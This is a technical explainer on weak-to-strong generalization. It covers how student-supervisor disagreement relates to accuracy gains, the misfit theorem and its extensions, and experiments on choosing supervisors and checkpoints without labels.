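# Using student-supervisor disagreement to choose supervisors and checkpoints without labels

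## Choosing a supervisor or a checkpoint without correct answers

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from examples with answers. The answers often come from a fallible source, such as a crowd worker, a panel of experts, a set of hand-written rules or another model. That source is the *supervisor* (also called a teacher, overseer or weak model), and the model trained on its answers is the *student*. A student rarely copies its supervisor exactly, and running both on the same unlabeled questions shows how often their answers differ. Researchers disagree about how useful this rate is for choosing among supervisors, or among versions of a student, without an answer key.

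Much of the current work goes back to an experiment at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so they used a small model in place of the person. They fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. The student usually did better than its supervisor but worse than the large model trained on correct labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student outperforms the weaker supervisor that labeled its training data.

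Their yardstick is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

The numerator of the PGR is the *gain*. When outputs are numbers scored by average squared error, the gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's, so a positive gain still means improvement. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two Anthropic researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and that a team of nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Both scores required a test set with correct answers.

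### Why the answers may be missing

Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody will have correct labels for tasks that superhuman models can solve but people cannot evaluate. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

Judging answers becomes difficult well before models reach superhuman ability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree about what counts as success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to judge. Most people can spot a bus in a photograph, for example, without being able to define one. The paper calls fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement on them is "systematically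 flawed". One example is deciding what a body of experiments implies about a model's safety. Hiring more graders doesn't fix systematic flaws, because it averages out random mistakes but not shared ones.

In other cases, the answers exist but take too much expert time to collect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 individual criticisms of scientific papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. Expert verdicts are also noisy. The same paper describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions independently. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Even tasks with clear criteria can produce more work than experts can grade. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics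 manuscripts at once in October 2026, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complained in *The Industrialization of Noise* that human readers could not keep up. Their essay is a polemic, but the problem of scale is real for any proof that no computer has checked.

### Three decisions

Someone who trains a student on imperfect labels has to choose a supervisor. The candidates may be models of different sizes, human experts, or both. Each produces its own labels, and training on those labels produces a separate student.

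Training software saves copies of the student at intervals, called *checkpoints*, and the developer normally keeps one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 training runs with between 10 and 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. With correct labels, a developer can watch accuracy and stop at the peak, a procedure that Burns and colleagues tried and described as cheating. Without them, a developer can keep the checkpoint that best predicts the supervisor's answers on held-out items, but this checkpoint can be much worse than the best one. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes AI agents that learned from a teacher model's demonstrations. In 10 of 11 runs, the checkpoint that best fit held-out demonstrations came from the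 first pass through the data, while the most successful one always came from the third pass or later. Selecting on fit would have lowered the success rate by between 2.1 and 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9.

Another choice is the *training recipe*, which consists of the loss function, the schedule and the other settings used to train a student on a given set of labels. The agents in the Anthropic experiment chose recipes by sending each attempt's predictions to a server that held the correct labels, then using the PGR it returned to decide what to try next. This method can't be used on a task without correct labels.

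### How disagreement relates to gain

Take a task with two possible answers, such as yes and no. Let *a* be the share of test items on which only the student is right, and *b* the share on which only the supervisor is right. On all other items both are right or both are wrong, and since there is only one wrong answer, they agree. The *disagreement rate* D is therefore

D = a + b

Burns and colleagues report the complement of this disagreement rate, student-supervisor agreement. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) call the same rate predictive churn in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, which studies what changes when a company replaces one version of a model with the next. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) study image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*, and call the items in *a* positive flips and those in *b* negative flips.

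Items on which student and supervisor agree add equally to both accuracies, so they cancel when one subtracts the supervisor's accuracy from the student's. What remains is gain = a − b. Now let q, the *correction share*, be the fraction of disagreements on which the student is right, q = a/D. Then a = qD and b = (1 − q)D, and

gain = a − b = D(2q − 1)

Since 2q − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the gain lies between −D and D. A student that agrees with its supervisor everywhere has the same accuracy as its supervisor and a PGR of 0. The sign of the gain cannot be determined from D, because it depends on whether q is above or below one half. Finding q requires correct answers on at least some of the disputed items.

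Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of items and a student disagrees with it on 20%.

| Correction share q | Only student right (a) | Only supervisor right (b) | Gain | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% | +16 points | 86% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 14% | −8 points | 62% |

The last row involves no student, only the supervisor's answers with a random fifth of them flipped. Because the supervisor was right 70% of the time, 70% of the flips spoil a correct answer and 30% fix a wrong one, so q is 0.3 and accuracy falls to 62%. Someone who only counts the differences between the two lists of answers gets 20% both here and for the excellent student in the first row.

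Random flips have a correction share of one minus the supervisor's accuracy, so they do more harm when the supervisor is better. At 90% accuracy, nine in ten random flips make a correct label wrong. A student of a good supervisor therefore has to be much better than chance at picking where to differ just to match the supervisor's accuracy.

The supervisor's accuracy also limits how much disagreement can be useful. A supervisor with 70% accuracy makes 30 mistakes per hundred items. If a student disagrees with it on 40 of them, the student must be wrong on at least ten items that the supervisor got right, so its accuracy can exceed the supervisor's by at most 20 points. In this example, each point of disagreement beyond 30% lowers the student's best possible accuracy.

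In real classifiers, disagreement is only loosely related to the difference in accuracy. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculate how much disagreement is possible between classifiers of known accuracy. Classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on as little as 1% of items, if the better one is right wherever the other is, or on as much as 19%, if they never make a mistake on the same item.

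With more than two possible answers, student and supervisor can both be wrong in different ways. Call the share of such items *d*. The gain is still a − b, because neither side scores on them, but the disagreement rate becomes D = a + b + d. If q still means the share of all disagreements on which the student is right, the identity picks up an extra term:

gain = D(2q − 1) + d

A student can now improve on its supervisor while being right on fewer than half of their disagreements. If only the student is right on 7% of items, only the supervisor is right on 5%, and both are wrong with different answers on 8%, then q is 0.35 and the gain is 2 points. In chess, where a position may allow dozens of moves, or in open-ended questions, a large part of D may be items that both get wrong, which do not affect the gain.

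### What each decision holds fixed

For a two-answer task, the identity turns into a formula for the thing a developer actually wants:

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + D(2q − 1)

All checkpoints of one run learn from the same supervisor, so its unknown accuracy cancels out when they are compared and only D(2q − 1) matters. If q stayed constant during training, the checkpoint with the most disagreement would be the best if q were above one half and the worst if it were below. In practice, q can change. A checkpoint with D = 10% and q = 0.8 has a gain of 6 points, while a later one with D = 20% and q = 0.6 has a gain of only 4, even though the student is right on most disagreements at both. The same formula applies to comparing training recipes that use the same labels, but there is less reason to expect q to stay constant, since a new loss function may change which of the supervisor's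 answers the student rejects as well as how many.

Choosing among supervisors is harder because the first term, the supervisor's accuracy, no longer cancels. Suppose supervisor X is 80% accurate, and its student disagrees with it on 5% of items and is right on 70% of those. The student is then 82% accurate. Supervisor Y is 70% accurate, and its student disagrees on 20% of items and is right on 75% of those. Y's student disagrees more, is right in a larger share of its disagreements and gains five times as much, but at 80% accuracy it is still the worse model. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose a rule for choosing among students of different supervisors. It subtracts a measure of disagreement from each supervisor's error, which must be known beforehand. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove the stronger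 result that, for a class of linear students, even knowing the gain from every supervisor and every weighted mixture of them may not be enough to tell which mixture produces the best student.

All of these decisions require only a ranking, which takes less information than an estimate of accuracy. If an estimate is ten points too high for every checkpoint, it still ranks them correctly. But a method that comes within three points of the truth for each checkpoint could get the order wrong in a run where the best and worst are 3.5 points apart.

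A better ranking rule also does not guarantee a better model than the default of keeping the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues tested a label-free rule that finds the most common answer to each question among all checkpoints of a run and keeps the checkpoint that matches those answers most often. This rule uses agreement among checkpoints, not agreement with a supervisor. Across 60 runs on mathematics problems, it beat selection by validation loss, the usual measure of fit to held-out answers, by 0.85 points. Its advantage over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to +0.37. Selecting by accuracy on roughly 300 labeled examples did no better against the last checkpoint, so the lack of labels does not fully explain the small gain.

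### Three views of disagreement

The main positions in the literature amount to different beliefs about q. Charikar and colleagues interpret disagreement as improvement. They study numerical outputs, where the counterpart of D is the *misfit*, the student's average squared distance from its supervisor's labels. They prove that the gain is at least as large as the misfit under certain conditions on the student.

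Others treat disagreement as a sign of error. They start from a bound, stated as a lemma in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), that two models cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If they differ on 20% of items, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. The bound does not show which one. A stronger student is not necessarily more reliable, because it can be confidently wrong where its supervisor has blind spots, a failure that *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines.

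Li and Cai argue that without correct labels, it is impossible to reliably determine whether a student will be better or worse than its supervisor. They construct two cases with the same inputs, the same two supervisors and the same students, and therefore the same disagreements. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor in one case and better in the other. Any procedure that uses no correct labels will misjudge whether the student is better or worse at least half the time in one of the two cases, however much unlabeled data it has.

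## The misfit theorem, in which disagreement equals improvement

The best argument for treating disagreement as a sign of improvement is the theorem by Charikar and colleagues that links misfit to gain. Li and Cai's impossibility result does not contradict it, because the theorem assumes that the student can represent the correct answers, and in both of Li and Cai's cases the student can't.

### The theorem

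Charikar and colleagues divide a model into two parts. A large pretrained network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small function called the head converts that list into a prediction. Training on the supervisor's labels changes only the head. On this account, a stronger model is one with a better representation, which makes new tasks easier to learn, much as knowing several languages makes it easier to learn Italian.

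Let T(x) be the correct value for an input x, W(x) the supervisor's label and S(x) the student's prediction. Averaging over all inputs gives

- supervisor error = average of (W − T)²
- student error = average of (S − T)²
- misfit = average of (S − W)²

Computing the misfit takes no correct answers, while both errors require them.

The theorem has three conditions. The set of functions that the student can represent must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear heads satisfy this. The set must also contain T, a condition known as realizability. Finally, training must find the function in the set with the smallest misfit. Then

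student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit. The supervisor can be of any size and make any kind of mistake.

Suppose two equally common inputs both have a correct value of 5, and the supervisor answers 6 and 8. Its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. If the student can only give the same number for both inputs, its best fit to the supervisor's answers is 7, which has a misfit of 1 and an error of 4. The error falls by 1, which equals the misfit. Giving one answer for both inputs removes the incorrect difference between the supervisor's answers, but the average is still too high.

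### The proof

We can treat each function as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their functions. T lies inside the student's set and W usually lies outside it. S is the projection of W onto the set, meaning the point in the set closest to W.

Write W − T as (W − S) + (S − T), then square and average:

supervisor error = misfit + student error + 2 × average of (W − S)(S − T)

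The theorem follows if the last average is not negative. To prove that, move a small fraction t of the way from S toward T, to the point S + t(T − S). Since S and T are both in the set, convexity guarantees that this point is too. No point in the set is closer to W than S is, so

average of (S + t(T − S) − W)² ≥ average of (S − W)²

Expanding the left side, cancelling the misfit from both sides and dividing by t leaves

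2 × average of (W − S)(S − T) + t × student error ≥ 0

This holds for every t between 0 and 1. As t shrinks to zero, the second term disappears, so the average of (W − S)(S − T) cannot be negative. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

The angle at S between the directions to W and T is at least 90 degrees, so the misfit theorem is an inequality version of Pythagoras' theorem. If the set is a linear subspace, which has no edges, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and, as Li and Cai note, the gain equals the misfit. An edge can make the gain larger than the misfit. If the student in the example could not answer above 6, it would answer 6, and the misfit would be 2 and the gain 4.

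### What each condition does

The sign of the gain depends on realizability. Suppose the correct values in the example were 6 and 8, so that the supervisor was perfect. The student would still answer 7 and the misfit would still be 1, but the gain would be −1. Li and Cai show that, for any student that projects onto a linear subspace, the gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, minus the error the student would have after training on correct labels. Realizability makes the second term zero. Without it, disagreement can measure how much worse the student is than the supervisor, as Charikar and colleagues found when they made the weaker model the student.

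The best-fit condition restricts the theorem to one function in the set. In the original example, a student that answered 5 to both inputs would have a misfit of 5 and no error. A student that answered 9 to both would also have a misfit of 5, but an error of 16. A checkpoint from the middle of training could be like either student. The theorem covers only the student with the smallest misfit in its set, so it gives no reason to keep the checkpoint, or use the recipe, that disagrees with the supervisor most.

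Penalties on the student's weights also move the student away from the best fit. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. It proves that, in the limit of many inputs and dimensions, the student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. If the supervisor's penalty was ideal or too large, the student's penalty still makes it disagree with the supervisor, but the disagreement never helps.

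Convexity made it possible to step from S toward T without leaving the set. Convexity holds for a linear head on a fixed representation, but not in general when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they updated the whole network, so the guarantee doesn't cover the setting with the largest gains.

Together these conditions imply that a student can be too flexible. If it can represent the supervisor's answers exactly, it fits them best by copying them, and both misfit and gain are zero. Restricting the student raises the misfit, which helps as long as the student can still represent the correct function. But the misfit continues to rise after the student can no longer do so. In the example, a student that can only answer 0 has a misfit of 50 and an error of 25, five times the supervisor's.

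Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that come close to the truth without reaching it and that learn from a limited number of examples. Let ε be the error of the best function in the student's set, and n the number of examples the supervisor labels. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

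where C measures the complexity of the head. These corrections shrink slowly. One part of the O(√ε) term is 2√(ε × supervisor error), which comes to 0.1 when ε is 0.01 and the supervisor's error is 0.25. Halving the terms that depend on n takes sixteen times as many examples. Estimating ε requires correct labels, so a developer without any can measure the misfit but not how much to subtract from it.

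### Tests on synthetic tasks and molecules

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks. They used a random five-layer network as the true representation and built each task by putting a random linear head on it. The supervisor was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one, both pretrained on ten such tasks. For each of 100 new tasks, they trained the supervisor's head on correct labels, had the supervisor label 2,000 fresh inputs and trained the student's head on those labels. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, whether the student started with the true representation or had to learn one. They stayed nearly equal when a nonlinear function added after the head made the student's set non-convex. These tasks favored the theorem because every correct answer came from a head of the kind the student was learning.

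For a test on real data, they predicted physical properties of molecules in three datasets, ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model trained on chemical structures. The eight supervisors were two-layer models with much less pretraining, and the width of their internal layers ranged from 8 to 96. In their plots, gain again rose with misfit.

They also used these experiments to test their selection rule, which keeps the student for which supervisor error minus misfit is smallest. Under the theorem's conditions, this difference is an upper limit on the student's error. The results for Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, are averages over three splits of the data.

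| Supervisor's hidden size | Supervisor error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The rule picks the best student. Lower in the ranking, it puts three neighboring pairs in the wrong order, but the true errors within each pair differ by only about 0.01. The supposed upper limit fails in every row because the misfit overstates the gain by 0.04 to 0.17.

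The rule was less reliable on the other datasets. On ESOL it again chose the best student, but it ranked the fourth-best student last. It also gave the best student a value of −0.89. An upper limit on a squared error cannot be negative, so the correction terms must have been large. On FreeSolv it chose a student with an error of 5.00 when one with 3.84 was available. Choosing the supervisor with the largest hidden size would have given the same student on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78. Charikar and colleagues do not compare their rule with ranking by supervisor error alone, so it is unclear how much the misfit contributed.

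The rule requires the supervisor's true error, so it saves labels only if that error is known from another source, such as an expert's past record on similar questions. A developer who has labeled test items can usually use them to score the students directly.

Ranking supervisors by misfit alone can favor the wrong one even when the theorem holds perfectly. If gain equals misfit, a supervisor with an error of 0.9 and a misfit of 0.5 ranks above one with an error of 0.3 and a misfit of 0.1, but its student has an error of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the other student.

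Misfit alone is more useful for comparing different students of a single supervisor, because the supervisor's error is the same for each student and cancels out. A larger misfit then implies a smaller upper bound on the student's error. This ranking needs no labels, but it requires every student to be able to represent the truth.

### From numbers to categories

Most tasks for language models have categories as answers, and developers train on them with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to cross-entropy by using a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function ψ and measures the gap at x between ψ and the straight line that touches it at y:

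B(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives the squared difference (x − y)². Another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Every Bregman divergence obeys a version of the Pythagorean inequality, so essentially the same proof works, and under similar conditions

student cross-entropy ≤ supervisor cross-entropy − KL(student‖supervisor)

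Swapping the two models in the KL divergence changes its value. Ordinary training minimizes KL(supervisor‖student), but the theorem requires the student to minimize the reverse, KL(student‖supervisor). The theorem also requires a convex set, which a linear head followed by the usual conversion to probabilities does not give. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by letting the student average the outputs of k heads, which adds an error term of order √(c/k) for c categories.

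Misfit can still be measured without labels here, because it depends only on the two models' probabilities. But the theorem guarantees a gain in cross-entropy, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on every item and its student gives it 90%. The misfit is 0.23, and the cross-entropy falls from 0.51 for the supervisor to 0.11 for the student. Both models choose the correct answer on every item, so the disagreement rate and the gain in accuracy are both zero.

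In their language experiments, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained three larger versions of GPT-2 on labels from the same small GPT-2 supervisor, using 100 heads each. On all four datasets, the larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss. Ranking the students by misfit therefore gave the correct order, but this was an easy test because larger versions of a pretrained model usually do better anyway. Two students of an image classifier showed the same pattern on two datasets.

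The gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed much of this gap to a failure of realizability, since even students trained on correct labels had substantial test loss. When they replaced the correct answers in the evaluation with the predictions of the best such student, gain and misfit matched more closely, though this check requires correct labels.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the same inequality for reverse KL. In their version for limited data, halving the terms that depend on the number of examples takes four times as many examples instead of sixteen. They also proved, without assuming convexity or realizability, that the losses of student and supervisor differ by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the two models, much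 as the disagreement rate limits the gain in accuracy.

Yao and colleagues give an intuitive reason to prefer reverse KL. Ordinary KL pushes the student to match all of the supervisor's probabilities, including small, unreliable ones, whereas reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers the supervisor gives with confidence. They compared the two losses on models that judge which of two chatbot responses is more helpful or harmless. Reverse KL produced the more accurate student in all 12 combinations of models in the main experiments. With the reverse losses, the student at least matched its supervisor in 10 of the 12 and was less accurate in the other two. KL divergence is never negative, so a developer who treated misfit as a guarantee of higher accuracy would have wrongly expected improvement in those two as well.

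The advantage also depended on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In one comparison, when Yao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the training labels, reverse KL raised accuracy from 81.7% to 90.0%. With 50% swapped, it lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 45.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Dropping convexity

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both convexity and realizability. They average over the randomness in training as well as over inputs. Many different supervisors could have led to the same student, and their average, weighted by how likely each one is, serves as a reference point that Xu and colleagues call the posterior mean teacher. For squared loss, they prove that

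expected gain ≥ expected misfit − 2 × √(expected student error) × √(expected squared distance from student to posterior mean teacher)

The subtracted term, or residual, is zero if the student matches the posterior mean teacher. Such a student has averaged out the chance effects of one supervisor's training, and its misfit consists entirely of those effects.

This bound is more general than the earlier ones but less useful to a developer without labels. The developer can still compute the misfit, but the residual contains the student's true error, which is what the developer wants to know. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the posterior mean teacher generally cannot be computed. They approximate it by averaging the predictions of several supervisors, and students trained on these averages had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor.

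They work out in full the case of a ridge regression student with random features. The supervisor's weights vary randomly around a fixed average with variance B, and it labels n inputs, where n is smaller than the input dimension d. As the student becomes much wider, the residual goes to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − n/d), so the guaranteed gain is B/2 when n is half of d. The misfit falls as the student grows in this example, the opposite of what Mulgund and Pabbaraju saw with GPT-2. Choosing the student size with the highest misfit would therefore favor small students, whose residual may still be large.

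### Disagreement between representations

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, compare the two models' representations instead of their answers. They assume that both models can do the task well and that the supervisor's mistakes come mainly from noise in its own training labels. In their example, the supervisor might identify a car's brand from the shape of its body, and the student from its logo. Label noise distorts what the supervisor learns about body shapes. The resulting errors resemble random label noise to the student, which can average them out over many examples.

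Let d_w be the number of independent directions that the supervisor's representation uses, d_s the number that the student's uses and m a measure of their overlap. If the student learns from N labels and noise is the only important source of error, then for normally distributed features

student error / supervisor error = [m + (d_s/N)(d_w − m)] / d_w

The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the directions they share, but scales the noise in the supervisor's other directions by d_s/N. The PGR is at least one minus the fraction of the supervisor's noise that remains in the student. With d_w = 200, d_s = 100 and N = 1,000, the guaranteed PGR falls from about 0.86 at an overlap of 10 to about 0.50 at an overlap of 90.

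This appears to predict the PGR without any labels, since the dimensions and the overlap come from the models' features. Dong and colleagues tested it on estimating people's ages from photographs, with five image networks as supervisors. The overlap was about 87% of the supervisor's dimensions for the two smallest networks and 58% for the three largest, and the PGR tended to be higher when this share was lower. But the shares within each group were almost identical, so they would be little help in choosing among the three largest supervisors. In a language experiment with full fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues measured dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters that kept 90% of a model's accuracy, which requires labels.

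Confirming the assumption about noise also requires labels. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise in a synthetic task until it no longer dominated, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. Xu and colleagues found that noise was by far the smaller part of the error in their fine-tuned language models, so the formula may not apply to those models.

Even an accurate prediction of PGR can be a poor basis for choosing a supervisor. In the age experiment, adding noise to the training labels raised the PGR, because it left more supervisor error for the student to remove. Giving the supervisor more correctly labeled examples lowered the PGR, even though it made the student more accurate.

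## Disagreement and improvement in language-model experiments

The misfit theorem does not cover fine-tuning a whole network, so experiments are needed to test whether disagreement accompanies improvement in language models. Burns and colleagues made the first large set of measurements, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. Random guessing scores 50% on these questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best next move. The third was reward modeling, in which the model had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

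Students that simply trained on the supervisor's labels beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when the student and supervisor were close in size. On reward modeling, it was usually about 0.1. The language and reward-modeling tasks have two possible answers, so a positive gain on them means most of the students' disagreements were corrections.

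### Agreement after training

Burns and colleagues also measured how often each trained student gave its supervisor's answer on test questions. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That can only happen if the student copies errors. On a two-answer task, agreement is made up of the items both get right and the items both get wrong. The supervisor's accuracy is made up of the items both get right and the items only the supervisor gets right. Subtracting one from the other gives

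agreement − supervisor accuracy = copied errors − new errors

where a new error is a mistake by the student on an item that the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student agrees with it on 85% of items, the student has copied at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 errors per hundred items.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially on the supervisors' mistakes. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it was trained to fit. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited fine-tuning data. On the language tasks, accuracy rose along with disagreement as student size increased.

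The chess results fit this pattern less well. Agreement again fell as students grew, but with the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat. Some of the larger students' extra disagreement may have been one wrong move in place of another. Ranking the students of these supervisors by disagreement would have put the largest well ahead, even though all were about equally good.

### A loss that rewards disagreement

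To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers. They call the result the auxiliary confidence loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

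This has the same effect as training on a weighted average of the supervisor's and student's answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20%, the student's prediction rounds to "yes", and α is 0.75. The target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student's prediction outweighs the supervisor's label. The cutoff for rounding moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which requires knowing or estimating how common each answer is.

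With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It also lowered agreement, mainly on items that the supervisor had got wrong. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On a two-answer task this means that the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors, because

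student accuracy − agreement = corrected errors − copied errors

The comparison is unusually clean, since the supervisor, the labels and the pretrained student stayed the same and only the loss changed.

The loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, though, whether they are right or wrong. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it did not help on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with correct labels. A developer without labels could see that the loss had raised disagreement, but not that the extra disagreement was mainly over the supervisor's mistakes.

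### Errors that students can and cannot copy

Burns and colleagues suspected that the kind of error in the labels mattered as much as the number of errors, and tested this with artificial supervisors. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that one model computed for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor, and its agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy.

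They then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the accuracy was the same. The features don't predict random flips, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, removing the added noise but keeping the supervisor's systematic errors.

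The same thing happened in fine-tuned language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different errors, for example by flipping the answers to the longest questions. PGR varied widely across these sets. Students quickly learned to reproduce the errors on long questions, but when the errors were random, they often kept improving throughout training.

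In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, so that copying it took no skill. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. If so, students of human supervisors could copy many more errors than the students in these experiments did.

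### Results with newer models

Later experiments have reproduced the gains, but not always at the same size. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in judging chat responses, mathematical solutions and code. Most of the existing methods they tuned reached a PGR of only about 0.2. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reported better results with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which did far better after training with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as its supervisor than either model did alone.

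In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the AI agents found some methods that use disagreement on individual training items. One, with a PGR of 0.93, uses it to flag labels that may be wrong rather than to measure the finished student. The method extracts an answer from the student's internal states and compares it with the supervisor's label. If the two differ, it gives the item very little weight, because at least one of them must be wrong.

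Like the confidence loss, such methods depend on what the student already knows. One of the agents' ideas, which relied heavily on the student's answers before fine-tuning, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those answers were much weaker. When Wen and colleagues tried another idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's weak preferences, which gave the method too little information to correct the labels.

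### Similarity before training

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts how much the student improves. If so, measuring similarity could help a developer choose a supervisor without first training a student on each candidate.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their score, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, corrects for this. It starts from the observed agreement, which is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

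observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

Next comes the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same quality. Let P₁ and P₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k the number of options:

expected = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a score of 1 means that they agree completely. For definite answers to two-option questions, the formula simplifies to

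CAPA = 1 − D / (disagreement expected from unrelated models)

Observed agreement can be measured without labels, but P₁ and P₂ require them and can change the sign of the result. Two models that disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions have a CAPA of 0.52 if both are 70% accurate, but −0.11 if both are 90% accurate. The negative value means that they agree less often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

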